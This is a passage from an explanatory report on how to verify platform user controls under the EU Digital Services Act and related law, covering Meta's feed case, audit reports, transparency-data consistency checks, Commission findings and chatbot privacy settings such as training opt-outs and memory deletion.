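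Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which checks whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. Fabbri, who reports the appeal, thinks a ruling for Meta might let the company restore the old design for Dutch users.

### The rest of the EU

Meta made the change only in the Netherlands. EDRi and its partners reported this in May 2026, and Fabbri, writing in July or later, still distinguished the Dutch version from the one in the rest of the EU. A user in Belgium therefore has the same rights under Articles 27 and 38 as a user in the Netherlands, but the Belgian user's feed still resets.

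On 5 May, the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán announced two formal investigations into Meta, after complaints and a review by its own staff (*Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram*, 2026). The first concerns whether people can select and change their preferred recommender system directly and easily, as Article 27(3) requires. The second concerns whether the interfaces use deception or manipulation to steer people away from a feed without profiling, which would break Article 25(1).

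The regulator can impose a fine of up to 6% of turnover. Carolan (2026), in *Ireland Moves Deeper into DSA Oversight with New Meta Dark Patterns Probe*, says this could be up to $12 billion per violation and suggests the process could take two to three years. The first enforcement action under the DSA, against X, came about 24 months after the European Commission began assessing the company.

### What can be checked by using the app

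Anyone with a phone can check whether a non-profiled feed is available, easy to reach and lasting. A tester looks for the option on each screen, counts the taps needed to reach it, selects it, closes the app, and checks the feed after an hour, a day and the next update. If the profiled feed returns even once without the tester selecting it, the choice isn't persistent. These checks don't require access to Meta's models, which is a large part of why a court could settle the matter in ten days.

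Testing one account cannot show that every user has the feature. When Meta's change had not reached 4% of users, a tester with one randomly chosen account had a 96% chance of missing the problem. The tester would have needed about 74 such accounts for a 95% chance of including at least one affected user, since 0.96⁷⁴ ≈ 0.05.

None of this shows whether the feed avoids profiling. A feed labelled "Following" could show only posts from followed accounts and still leave out those that the platform expects the person to skip. The Dutch case didn't require anyone to check this, because Bits of Freedom's complaint was about whether users could reach the option and keep it on. The accounting firms that audit platforms each year use other methods to examine the same duty.

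### Testing whether the feed avoids profiling

If a feed doesn't use a person's viewing history, changing that history shouldn't change the feed. A researcher could test this with eight new accounts that have the same age, language, location and settings, and follow the same 100 accounts. For a week, the researcher uses four of them to watch cooking videos in the profiled feed and the other four to watch football. The researcher then switches all eight to the non-profiled feed, loads it at the same moment on each, and records the first 50 posts each account gets.

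The Jaccard index (shared posts divided by all the different posts in both feeds) measures the overlap. Even accounts with the same history won't match perfectly, so the question is whether accounts with different histories differ by *more* than those do. (The numbers here are invented.)

| Pair of accounts | Posts in common, out of 50 | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Same history | 45 | 45 / 55 ≈ 0.82 |
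| Different histories, profile not used | 44 | 44 / 56 ≈ 0.79 |
| Different histories, profile used | 30 | 30 / 70 ≈ 0.43 |

Eight accounts, four with a cooking history and four with a football history, form 12 pairs with the same history and 16 with different histories. The researcher subtracts the average overlap of the different-history pairs from that of the same-history pairs. The pairs aren't independent, because each account belongs to seven of them, so an ordinary significance test would exaggerate the evidence. A permutation test avoids this problem. There are 35 ways to divide eight accounts into two groups of four, and the researcher calculates the same difference for each. If the real division gives the largest difference, the p-value is 1/35, or about 0.03. If 12 of the 35 divisions give a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 12/35, or about 0.34, which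 is no evidence of profiling. With six accounts there would be only ten possible divisions, so the p-value could never fall below 0.1.

Several details could spoil the result:

- **Histories that never registered.** TikTok's records of some test accounts lacked their likes and follows. The researcher should therefore compare the accounts' profiled feeds too. If those don't differ by history either, the test has shown nothing.
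- **Posts already seen.** A platform may hide a post because the account has watched it, which involves its history but hardly amounts to inferring its interests. The accounts should build their histories on videos from creators they don't follow.
- **Order.** Two feeds with the same 50 posts have a Jaccard index of 1 even if the platform has arranged them by predicted interest. In a chronological feed, the researcher can check the time stamps. In any other, they can count how many of the 1,225 possible pairs of posts appear in the same order in both feeds.
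- **Small effects.** If the profile decides only one or two posts in 50, eight accounts may not reveal it. A researcher who finds no difference should report the largest one that the test could have missed.

The test matters most where a non-profiled feed includes accounts the person doesn't follow, as a video feed might. The platform then has to pick from millions of posts by a rule outsiders can't see. A chronological feed of followed accounts leaves much less room for a hidden profile, and a researcher can check it for missing posts by visiting those accounts.

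Researchers comparing feeds should count ads separately from posts, because the YouTube test by Benzaamia and colleagues suggested that searches can affect ads even when personalisation is off. If ad systems count as recommender systems, as *The EU Digital Services Act* argues, Article 38 seems to require an option without profiling for ads too.

A feed can also pass the test while the platform continues to build the profile. The European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines suggested that platforms should not collect data for profiling while someone is using a non-profiled option. Meta objected that neither the DSA nor the GDPR contains such a ban, and that people who switched back would find their usual feed had got worse. The objection implies that Meta wants to keep learning from what people do in the chronological feed. A second stage of the experiment could check whether it does,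 by having accounts with identical histories watch different posts in the non-profiled feed for a week and then return to the profiled one. If their profiled feeds then differed more than those of accounts that had watched the same posts, the platform would have been learning from what they watched in the non-profiled feed.

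## Official audits and regulators' findings

Researchers who test a control from outside see only what the platform's system returns. Official auditors can see more, because platforms must give them access to relevant data and premises for the yearly audits under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act. With that access, auditors could check things that researchers can't test with bots, such as whether the ranking behind a non-profiled feed uses a person's viewing history. The public versions of the first audits contain little sign that auditors made such checks.

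### How an assurance audit works

The platform chooses and pays the auditing firm. The DSA bars firms that recently sold the platform other services related to the audited matters, limits a firm to ten years with the same client, and forbids fees that depend on the result. A firm that reaches unwelcome conclusions may still lose the contract the following year. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues discuss this risk as "audit capture" in *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026).

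The first audits followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work on anything other than past financial information. The standard describes five ways of gathering evidence. For an auditor checking whether a "Following" feed avoids profiling, they might look like this:

- **Inspection:** reading documents, settings or samples of code to see which data the feed uses.
- **Observation:** watching an engineer switch a test account to the feed.
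- **Inquiry:** asking the managers responsible how the feed works.
- **Confirmation:** getting corroboration directly from a third party, although few outsiders know anything about a platform's ranking.
- **Re-performance:** switching an account to the feed independently and checking the result.

These techniques come from financial auditing, where the systems under review change slowly. If a company's software blocks any payment without two signatures today, it will probably do so tomorrow. But a recommender system retrains on new data and its engineers keep altering it, so a control that works on the day of the audit may be weaker a month later.

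For each obligation, the auditor concludes that the platform's compliance is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". An auditor who can't reach a conclusion must explain why, and may issue a disclaimer of opinion. A platform whose audit isn't fully positive has a month to set out how it will follow the recommendations or justify not following them. The European Commission's audit rules require evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable, but neither they nor the DSA specify how much is enough, leaving this largely to professional judgement.

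### What the auditors checked

Solarova and colleagues compared four audit reports from the first round, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and its competitor KPMG audited TikTok. All four platforms have the same duty under Article 27(3) to let people select and change how a feed orders its content, but the auditors checked different things:

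| Platform | Auditor | What the auditor reported | What that could establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | EY | It inspected recommendations before and after changing the options, and found that the options had an influence | That the control does something |
| Facebook and Instagram | EY | The option was available at any time and "directly and easily accessible" | That the control exists and is easy to reach |
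| TikTok | KPMG | It lacked the evidence to determine whether the options worked properly throughout the period | Nothing either way |

The YouTube check comes closest to testing the control's effect, but EY's public report doesn't give the size of that effect or mention a comparison account with unchanged settings. Without one, a before-and-after comparison means little, because feeds vary even when nobody changes a setting. EY may have used a comparison account, or read code that made one unnecessary, and described this in a confidential annex.

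EY's finding about Meta is easier to compare with other evidence. In October 2025, a Dutch court ruled against Meta, finding the option missing or too hard to reach on several screens. The court examined the design of summer 2025, at least a year after the audited period, so EY and the court could both have been right. They may also have understood "easily" differently. EY's reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical in method and conclusions, which Solarova and colleagues find odd for two separate services.

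Solarova and colleagues argue that auditors can verify that the non-profiled option under Article 38 exists but can't assess whether it avoids profiling. That seems too pessimistic. An auditor who inspects the code and the data it loads could find out whether the ranking uses the profile, and could catch a small effect that a test with eight bots would miss. Indirect cases are harder. If a feed ranks posts by popularity among "people in your area", for example, the auditor would have to decide whether that counts as profiling.

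The same pattern of checking rules rather than results appears in the parts of the audits about advertising:

- **Ads based on sensitive data.** Article 26(3) bans targeting that relies on profiling with data about health, religion, sexual orientation and similar matters. EY confirmed that YouTube's advertisers could choose only from a list without such categories. For Meta, it noted that advertisers were contractually responsible for the data they used. KPMG tested whether TikTok blocked ads that contained forbidden keywords.
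- **Ads shown to minors.** Article 28(2) bans ads based on profiling when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that the person is a minor. EY accepted the age people state as the measure of certainty for Meta, which shows no ads to users it identifies as minors. For YouTube, EY said it had validated the sorting of adults and minors "with reasonable accuracy" but published no accuracy figure.

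A list of permitted categories limits what an advertiser can request but not what a delivery model can infer from behaviour, so an ad for a diabetes product could reach mostly diabetics without anyone selecting them. Meta's "See less" control for ad topics has a similar gap.

Auditors can also check a platform against its own unreliable descriptions. Solarova and colleagues cite TikTok explanations that referred to comments an account had never made. An auditor who checked only whether the explanation tool existed and was clearly worded would have missed the error.

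### Does candour lead to worse conclusions?

Solarova and colleagues write that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor acknowledged limits, while other platforms received positive ones despite similar difficulties. They suggest that the audits treat confidence inconsistently. If they are right, a platform that can choose its auditor has an incentive to avoid a candid one.

Four reports are too few to establish a link between how candid a report is and how bad its conclusions are. By chance alone, the most candid report would also have the worst conclusions one time in four, or one time in three if the near-identical Facebook and Instagram reports are counted as one. KPMG audited only TikTok, so the comparison also can't separate the effect of candour from differences between the two firms or between TikTok and the other platforms.

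Admissions of missing evidence should also go with worse conclusions, because an auditor who lacks sufficient evidence of compliance isn't supposed to give a positive conclusion. The important question is whether EY had the evidence that KPMG lacked. The public reports don't settle this because the detailed procedures are in the annexes, and Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that they could analyse only what the auditors reported doing.

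The wording of the reports suggests that KPMG may also have reached a worse conclusion about TikTok than EY did about YouTube because it set a harder test. KPMG asked whether TikTok's options had altered recommendations appropriately "throughout the entire Evaluation Period", and said it couldn't assess all the changes TikTok made to its systems in that time. EY's statement about YouTube compares outputs before and after a change of options, which is much easier to check.

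One of the TikTok examples doesn't fit the pattern. KPMG issued a disclaimer on Article 28(1), the general duty to protect minors, because the Commission already had proceedings open on the subject. KPMG was withholding judgement, so the disclaimer shouldn't be read as a negative finding.

More audit reports would help. The EU originally designated eight social media platforms as very large, and *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) lists FTI Consulting and Holistic AI as auditors alongside EY and KPMG. Each report covers many obligations, so a researcher could record, for each one, whether the auditor stated a limit and what it concluded, and then compare obligations within the same firm.

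Solarova and colleagues expected auditing practice to develop after the first round. No similar comparison of the 2025 and 2026 rounds seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so it is unclear whether auditors now measure how much effect a control has. Better evidence exists about a related change, the standard format the EU introduced in 2025 for platforms' own transparency reports.

### Adding bots to the audit

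Solarova and colleagues want auditors to add tests with simulated users, while keeping traditional methods for matters that such tests can't examine, such as security and governance. Their example is the ban on profiling minors for ads. Researchers would create accounts for simulated users aged 14 to 17 and others aged 18 to 25, give both groups the same mix of interests, and have them use a platform for up to an hour a day over 20 days. They would then count the ads that match each account's interests. If the minors' accounts didn't get significantly fewer such ads, they would conclude that the platform profiles minors.

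This rule would often give the wrong answer. Small tests rarely find a significant difference, so a platform would be more likely to fail a smaller test. A platform that profiled nobody would also fail, because both groups would see equally few matching ads. And a platform that profiled minors half as much as adults could pass, although the law bans the practice entirely.

Comparing minors with other minors would work better, as in the test of a non-profiled feed. Researchers could give half of the accounts a history of gaming videos and the other half a history of beauty videos, then play the same sequence of videos on all of them and check whether the two groups got different ads.

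Solarova and colleagues acknowledge the usual weaknesses of bots, such as their artificial behaviour. An official auditor could at least avoid bans by asking the platform for test accounts, but the platform could then identify those accounts and treat them favourably.

### Checking a platform's disclosures against each other

Anyone can run a consistency test, which compares a platform's statements with each other. If two figures should match and don't, at least one is wrong or they measure different things. The tests so far have covered content moderation (the removal of posts and accounts) rather than user controls. They are still relevant because auditors and regulators rely on platforms' records when they assess controls.

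Sekwenz and colleagues applied three consistency tests to Instagram. The internal test compares figures within one report, the external test compares different kinds of disclosure, and the historical test compares one period with the next.

In its first report under the DSA, Instagram didn't assign 71.4 million of its 76.3 million removals to a listed category. Sekwenz and colleagues present the gap between the total and the category figures as a deviation, but it isn't an arithmetic error, because Instagram labelled the total as "including other violations". The fault is that readers couldn't learn the reason for about 94% of removals. Many of these may have been spam, a category that Instagram added in its next report, where it accounted for 29.6 million of 37 million removals.

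For the external test, they compared the account terminations in Instagram's reports with those in the DSA Transparency Database, a public EU database where platforms must record each moderation decision and the reasons for it:

| Instagram report | Terminations in the report | Terminations in the database | Database compared with report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 15.4 million | 9.0 million | 41% lower |
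| Third | 18.0 million | 12.6 million | 30% lower |
| Fourth | 18.5 million | 23.7 million | 28% higher |

The database opened in late September 2023, so comparing it with the first report would be unfair. In the fourth report's period, the database has the higher number, which suggests a difference in definitions or timing. Missing submissions alone would always leave the database with the lower number. Instagram's reports, for instance, count "terminations", while its database entries refer to "restrictions".

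Instagram's total removals fell by 51%, then 67%, then 44%, without an explanation in the reports. Instagram may have changed its rules, its software or how it counts removals, or users may have posted less spam. A historical test can identify a figure that needs explaining but can't show which explanation is correct.

The EU tried to fix such problems by requiring all platforms to use the same templates from July 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first results, for the second half of 2025. They compared the reports of eight platforms with 630 million database entries. The largest category was actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms and conditions, and here the two sources should agree:

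| Platform | Actions in its report | Actions in the database | Report divided by database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 183.9 million | 0.93 |
| Instagram | 55.9 million | 53.1 million | 1.05 |
| Pinterest | 184.3 million | 168.6 million | 1.09 |
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 169.2 million | 1.5 |
| LinkedIn | 4.0 million | 0.15 million | 27 |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.69 million | 29 |
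| YouTube, excluding ads | 30.0 million | 0.17 million | About 180 |

X reported 20.9 million such actions and recorded none in the database under that heading.

Meta's figures agree fairly well. This may be an improvement on the gaps that Sekwenz and colleagues found, although they counted account terminations, while Trujillo and colleagues counted a much wider set of actions. Meta's figures may also agree because both come from the same internal log, in which case they would match even if the log were wrong.

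Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no decision in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all its decisions as not automated, even though it made them almost instantly after the content appeared. X also took a median of 31 days to submit a decision, although the DSA requires submission "without undue delay". YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, 1.65 times the number of residents, active businesses and foreign tourists combined.

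Common templates made the data easier to check but did not make it reliable. Trujillo and colleagues could use software to compare hundreds of millions of records, whereas earlier researchers had to cross-check by hand.

Researchers could also apply this method to user controls by comparing how a platform's help page, system card, terms and conditions and audit report describe the same button. Meta's descriptions of "Show less", for example, are inconsistent.

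### What the European Commission concluded about time limits and parental controls

The Commission enforces the DSA's strictest duties, including those in Articles 34 and 35 to assess and reduce serious risks. Under these articles, it can fault a user control that works exactly as the platform says if the control does too little to reduce the risk.

On 10 July 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had breached the DSA through the addictive design of Facebook and Instagram. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations as the features of concern. It makes three criticisms of the tools Meta offers against them:

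- People can easily dismiss the time-management tools, including those that are on by default for teenagers, and the tools don't meaningfully reduce use.
- Parental controls work only if parents have enough technical skill and put time and effort into understanding them.
- Tips and links to mental health resources, on a separate "safety centre" page, don't seem to reduce the risk enough.

The Commission wants Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective screen-time breaks, and make its recommendations less dependent on engagement. It drew on Meta's risk assessments, internal data and answers to its questions, as well as published research and interviews with experts. But its announcement doesn't include figures for how often people dismiss the screen-time reminders or how much time the tools save. Outsiders therefore can't judge how strong the evidence is,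 though Meta has the right to see the investigation file.

In *Facebook and Instagram’s ‘addictive design’ may violate European law, EU Commission finds* (2026), a CNN story published by Egypt Independent, Meta spokesperson Ben Walters said the Commission's findings didn't accurately account for what Meta had done to protect teenagers. He pointed to Teen Accounts, which apply protections automatically and let parents block Instagram at night or limit it to 15 minutes a day.

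Both sides could be right about these facts. A parent can set a strict limit that a reminder doesn't impose, but many parents may never set one. The matter would be easier to settle with data on the share of teenagers whose parents have set a limit, and on how much less those teenagers use the app than similar teenagers without one.

According to the same CNN story, researchers at New York University and Northeastern University reported in June 2026 that 66% of Instagram's safety tools for young people either didn't work or were too hard to find. Because the figure combines two faults, it doesn't show how many tools were broken. The researchers also criticised how easily young people could dismiss the time reminders. Meta replied that the feature worked as intended, because it was meant to remind teenagers and let them decide, and that parents could set strict limits.

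Meta's answer is reasonable if the purpose of a control is to give people a choice. Someone who dismisses a reminder after an hour is exercising control over the app, at least in the sense of Meta's 2021 pillar. The answer is weaker as a response to the Commission, which was asking whether the tool reduces compulsive use. If the feed's design makes it hard to stop, a reminder that people can dismiss with one tap will mostly fail to help those who need it.

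The July findings are preliminary. Meta can reply in writing, and a final decision could bring a fine. No final decision appears to have followed by early December 2026. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis contestable and describes the announcement as largely strategic and symbolic.

### Other findings about user tools

In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the Digital Services Act. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", as quoted by Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. On 6 November the Commission added a preliminary finding about "rabbit holes", in which the For You feed recommends more and more of whatever a person interacts with, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission faulted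 both TikTok's assessment of this risk and its measures against it, according to Isola (2026) in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*.

Discussing the November finding in *C'est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs*, Loupia (2026) writes that TikTok may keep recommending weight-loss videos to someone who presses "Not interested" on one. The cloning experiment on TikTok makes this plausible, because its accounts had to reject every video on a topic, not just one, to reduce recommendations on that topic as much as they did.

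A case about a simpler kind of tool has already ended. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found fault with how Facebook and Instagram users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. On 30 November 2026 it accepted Meta's commitments to make both easier (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). The commitments are legally binding, and Meta has four months to carry them out. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*, people in the EU will be able to report illegal content in two clicks, and Meta avoids a fine. From the end of March 2027, anyone with an account can check this by counting the clicks, which is easier than checking whether a recommender has become "less engagement-oriented".

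Three days later the Commission issued another preliminary finding against Meta, this time about scam ads. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission criticized Meta for giving people inadequate tools to report such ads and said the risk had remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual risk assessments. Annual audits cover the duty to make these assessments, so the finding can be used to evaluate the auditors. If they gave Meta positive conclusions on the same risk in the same years, either they or the Commission misjudged it.

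### When American law treats a control as a promise

The United States has no general equivalent of the DSA, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can act against deceptive business practices. A company can therefore get into trouble for misdescribing a setting that no law required it to offer. Three settlements show how this works:

- In 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million over Apple's Safari browser. The FTC said that Google had told Safari users the browser's default settings would protect them from its tracking cookies for ads, and had then placed such cookies anyway. The penalty was for breaking an earlier FTC order against misrepresenting people's control over their data.
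- In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion. One of the FTC's allegations was that people who limited their posts to friends weren't told clearly enough that apps used by those friends could still get the data.
- In 2022 Google agreed to pay 40 states $391.5 million over location tracking. People who switched off "Location History" could still have their location stored through a separate setting, "Web & App Activity", which was on by default.

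Because these cases ended in settlements, no court decided whether the descriptions were deceptive.

A jury considered a similar question in *Rodriguez v. Google*, a class action in San Francisco over the "Web & App Activity" setting. People who had switched it off argued that Google kept collecting data about what they did in other companies' apps, through Google software built into those apps. Google replied that the data wasn't linked to their accounts or identities and that it had honoured their choice. In September 2025 the jury found Google liable and awarded about $425 million, far less than the $31 billion the plaintiffs had sought. The award came to little more than $4 for each of the roughly 98 million class members. Google said it would appeal.

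The jury upheld two claims for invasion of privacy and rejected a third, under a California law against unauthorised computer access. Although the verdict was not about deception, the setting's description was central to the case because it affected how much privacy a reasonable person would expect after switching the setting off.

A trial like this examines different evidence from an algorithm audit. The jurors had to compare what Google told people with what its software collected, and didn't need to estimate how much the switch changed anyone's ads. The lawsuit also gave the plaintiffs access to internal documents that outside researchers rarely see.

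The approach works best for definite promises, such as a switch labelled "off". A plaintiff would struggle to disprove a hedged promise, such as the one YouTube makes about "Not interested". A company that fears such lawsuits can make its controls match their descriptions, or make the descriptions vaguer, which costs less.

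## Controls and disclosures for generative AI

The jurors in the Google case had to decide what the company did with people's data after they switched a setting off. Most chatbot settings raise the same question. A person can ask a company not to train its models on their chats, to forget what they said last week or to delete a conversation, but they can't see what happens on the company's servers. Labels that mark images and videos as AI-made are much easier to check, because anyone can see whether a post has one.

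### What 22 companies offer

In *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) surveyed the settings of 22 companies in October 2026. They chose the ten largest technology companies, the ten most valuable AI companies on a Forbes list, and xAI and DeepSeek, which make popular chatbots but were on neither list. Four companies had no suitable product for the public, which left 18 companies with 30 products, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI.

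A language model collected the companies' privacy policies, help pages and developer documentation, and the researchers checked every page. They found 788 settings and actions that let someone stop or limit what a company or its AI does. They compared these with a taxonomy of five kinds of preference:

- **Presence:** whether an AI agent may be in a person's apps at all, and whether it may run in the background.
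- **Collection:** what the agent may record, including details such as a sentence the person deleted before sending a message.
- **Secondary use, sharing and human review:** whether the company may use the data for ads or training, pass it on, or let staff read it.
- **Persistence:** whether the agent may stay active after finishing its task.
- **Autonomy:** which decisions the agent may make without asking.

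The last two hardly arise with a feed, because a feed can't take actions such as buying a non-refundable plane ticket. In 19 of the 28 products where such a control applied, people could require the AI to get approval before acting.

The taxonomy is also a standard, under which a company should keep and use only what a person's task requires unless the person agrees to more. This standard is stricter than American law, so a product can fall short of it without breaking the law.

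| Control | Products that document it | What a user can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Delete data | 27 of 30 | The chat disappears from the history |
| Turn off or limit memory | 18 of 28 | New chats stop drawing on old ones |
| Opt out of model training | 18 of 29 | The switch stays off |
| Opt out of ad personalisation | 10 of 23 | The ads may change |
| Opt out of human review | 6 of 30 | Nothing |

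(The totals differ because some controls don't apply to every product.)

People can often stop a company from training a model on their chats, but rarely from having staff or contractors read them. Only 7 of 29 products let people opt out of analytics or product improvement. The documentation gave the default state of only 40% of the settings and actions, so many users can't tell from it whether they need to change anything.

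The number of controls a company offers is not a reliable measure of how much choice people have. Kochar and colleagues counted 48 for ChatGPT and 9 for DeepSeek, but a company can raise its count by splitting one switch into several or by writing more help pages. The team accessed everything from the United States, so it may have missed options available elsewhere. Most importantly, they state that the audit captures "the controls companies document, not whether they work as described".

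### Meta AI chats as a source for ads and posts

Meta (2025) announced in October that it would start using people's conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, to choose which posts and ads they see. The change took effect on 16 December 2025. Meta's example was someone who chats about hiking and then sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots.

Under the heading "You're in Control", Meta said that people can adjust what they see with Ads Preferences and feed controls, and can choose between talking and typing. It also said that it doesn't use conversations about subjects such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation to show ads, and that chats on WhatsApp don't affect a person's other Meta accounts unless the person has linked the accounts in the Accounts Center.

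None of these lets users stop Meta from using their chats. The first offers controls over the results, such as "See less", which had at best a modest effect in the Princeton experiment. MacRumors (2025) concluded that the only way to keep AI conversations out of targeting was not to use the AI. Meta may still hold information about people who avoid it, because the revised privacy policy also covers what others tell the AI about them, according to Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*.

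People's choice over whether Meta uses their AI chats for ads depends partly on where they live. Proton, which has a competing chatbot, lists the EU, the UK and South Korea as exceptions in *Meta is using private AI chats for ads* (2025). In Japan, a government working group examined how four large platforms use AI to deliver ads. It found that Meta uses the AI chats of people aged 18 and over, according to 日本時事新聞's *Meta AIとの会話を広告に使用 総務省WG、大手4社の利用者情報の点検結果まとめる* (2026).

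On 13 May 2026, Meta launched Incognito Chat, a text-only mode for Meta AI on WhatsApp. According to *WhatsApp's Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* (Jungco, 2026), Meta cannot read or save these chats. If that is true, Meta can't use them for ads either, so people can use this mode instead of avoiding the AI. But TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) reports scrutiny of the mechanism meant to let outsiders verify the system.

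The other change, which Meta announced in *Better Personalization and Changes to Controls for Your Activity From Other Businesses* (2026), was to use data sent by shops and other businesses to personalise feeds and AI responses as well as ads. Meta kept a setting that lets people refuse this personalisation, but withdrew another that let them disconnect the data from their account. The withdrawn setting was the successor to the "off-Facebook activity" tool, which Facebook had cited in 2021 as evidence of transparency and control. The announcement doesn't extend the remaining setting to AI chats, so people can refuse personalisation based on what they buy from other businesses, but not on what they discuss with the AI.

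Outside researchers could test Meta's promise about sensitive subjects with three groups of new accounts that behave identically except in their chats. One group would ask Meta AI about hiking, one about diabetes and one about the weather. If the hiking group got more ads for boots than the weather group, the researchers would know that the chats were affecting ads. They could then check whether the diabetes group got more ads for glucose monitors. Without the hiking group, finding no increase in those ads might only mean that Meta hadn't yet processed the chats.

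Meta's promise covers ads but not posts. Someone like Joanna, the woman in the Panoptykon tests whose feed was full of posts about illness, could ask Meta AI about a symptom and get more such posts without Meta breaking that promise.

Chatbots can also carry ads in their own answers. Wu and Bao (2025), in *Advertising in AI systems*, argue that people should be able to opt out of targeting there, and that the system should then choose ads without access to their personal data. The ads could still depend on the question. It follows that two people who have both opted out and ask the same question should have the same chance of seeing a given ad:

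P(ad | question, person A's data) = P(ad | question, person B's data)

A tester could ask the same question from accounts with different histories and compare how often each ad appears. The tester would need to repeat the question many times, because a chatbot's answers vary even when nothing else changes. Wu and Bao point out that this variation makes a violation hard to reproduce or verify.

### Why a training opt-out is hard to test

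In October 2026 Meta published new terms for business accounts that let it use content from websites connected to those accounts to "train" and improve its products. After a backlash, it postponed the terms from 30 October to 20 November, removed the word "train" and limited the uses to advertising and business products. Cole (2026), in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, notes that the terms still give Meta wide discretion to use the data to develop products.

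Users in the EU and the UK can object through a form in Meta's privacy centre, which asks for a reason. Two users who posted walkthroughs reported that Meta emailed them to say it had approved their objections. Cole, whose accounts are American, didn't see the option from the United States. She could see it when she used a VPN to appear to be in London, but the form returned an error message that it was available only in certain regions. Outsiders can therefore check who gets the form and whether an approval arrives, but these checks don't show what happened to the data.

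A training opt-out is harder to test than a feed button for three reasons. It has no visible output, while a feed shows its results on screen. Any effect has to wait for the next model, which may not appear for months, while a feed can change within minutes. And one person's chats are a tiny part of the training data. Meta AI had more than a billion monthly users in 2025, so if all of them contributed equally, leaving one person out would remove less than a billionth of the chats, too little to detect from the model's general behaviour.

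Researchers can get around the last problem by planting text that is unlikely to exist anywhere else:

1. They create 200 accounts and opt half of them out of training.
2. In each account's chats, they include a different invented sentence that ends in six random words.
3. They wait until the company releases a model trained after the chats took place.
4. From new accounts, they give the model the start of each sentence and ask it to continue.

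If the six words came from a list of 1,000, the chance of guessing them all in order would be one in 10¹⁸. A correct completion of an opted-out account's sentence would therefore be strong evidence that the company had trained on the chat, unless the sentence had leaked some other way. Using new accounts for the test matters because the model might have access to the earlier conversation through the original account.

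A failure to complete the sentence would prove much less. Models rarely memorise text that they see only once. Suppose that training on a planted sentence gives a 2% chance that the model can later complete it. (The figure is invented.) With one opted-out account, researchers would have a 2% chance of catching a company that ignored the setting. With 100, and if the sentences were independent, the chance would be

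1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

The accounts that allow training show whether the test can detect training. If the model completes several sentences from these accounts and none from the opted-out accounts, the setting probably works. If it completes none from either group, the result is inconclusive, since the company may have removed odd-looking text before training. Repeating a sentence in many chats makes the model more likely to memorise it, but also makes the sentence easier for a filter to remove as a duplicate.

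### Memory and deletion

Memory is easier to test, because it affects the next conversation. A tester could tell a chatbot about an allergy to lychees, then open a new chat and ask for dessert ideas. If the chatbot mentions the allergy, memory is on. The tester then deletes the memory, asks again in several new chats, and counts how often the chatbot suggests a lychee dessert, compared with a second account that never mentioned lychees. The count is needed because the chatbot might say it doesn't remember an allergy and still avoid lychees.

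The test can show that a chatbot still uses a memory, but not that the company has erased it. For example, one prototype assistant from Kochar and colleagues can discard a conversation when it ends, archive it without recalling it later, or keep the transcript without building a profile of the user. Someone who starts a new chat would get much the same answer in all three cases. A company may also store a fact both as a saved memory and in the original chat, so the fact could return if only the memory is deleted.

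Even a "temporary" chat can stay on a company's servers for some time. Kochar and colleagues report these limits from the companies' help pages:

| Mode | How long the company keeps the chat |
|---|---|
| Claude, incognito chat | 30 days |
| Gemini, temporary chat | 72 hours |
| Perplexity, incognito thread | 24 hours |

These controls also have exceptions. OpenAI may keep deleted chats beyond its usual 30 days if the law requires it. If someone turns off Gemini's "Keep Activity" setting but later submits feedback, Google also receives the previous day's chats and can use them to develop the product, so users could easily undo part of their earlier choice without realising it.

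People in Europe can test whether a company deletes their chats by requesting a copy of their data under the GDPR before deleting a chat and again after the retention period. The first copy shows whether the file would normally include chats. If the deleted chat is still in the second copy, the deletion failed. If it isn't, the company may have deleted it, or may still hold it in a form that the file doesn't include.

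Kochar and colleagues point out that people can inspect their own device to check that an agent running on it has kept nothing, but they have to trust the company when the agent runs in the cloud. Agents also pass data to other companies. In another prototype, an agent researched a phone on eight publishers' sites. When the user asked for privacy, the publishers that honoured the request stopped logging the agent's calls, but the AI provider's log hardly changed.

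### How a label gets onto a post

In February 2024 Nick Clegg, then at Meta, said it was important to help people know when photorealistic content "has been created using AI". Platforms do this by letting creators label their own posts and by checking files for marks that AI tools leave. These marks include ordinary metadata, signed records called Content Credentials (also called C2PA, after their technical standard) and invisible watermarks such as Google's SynthID.

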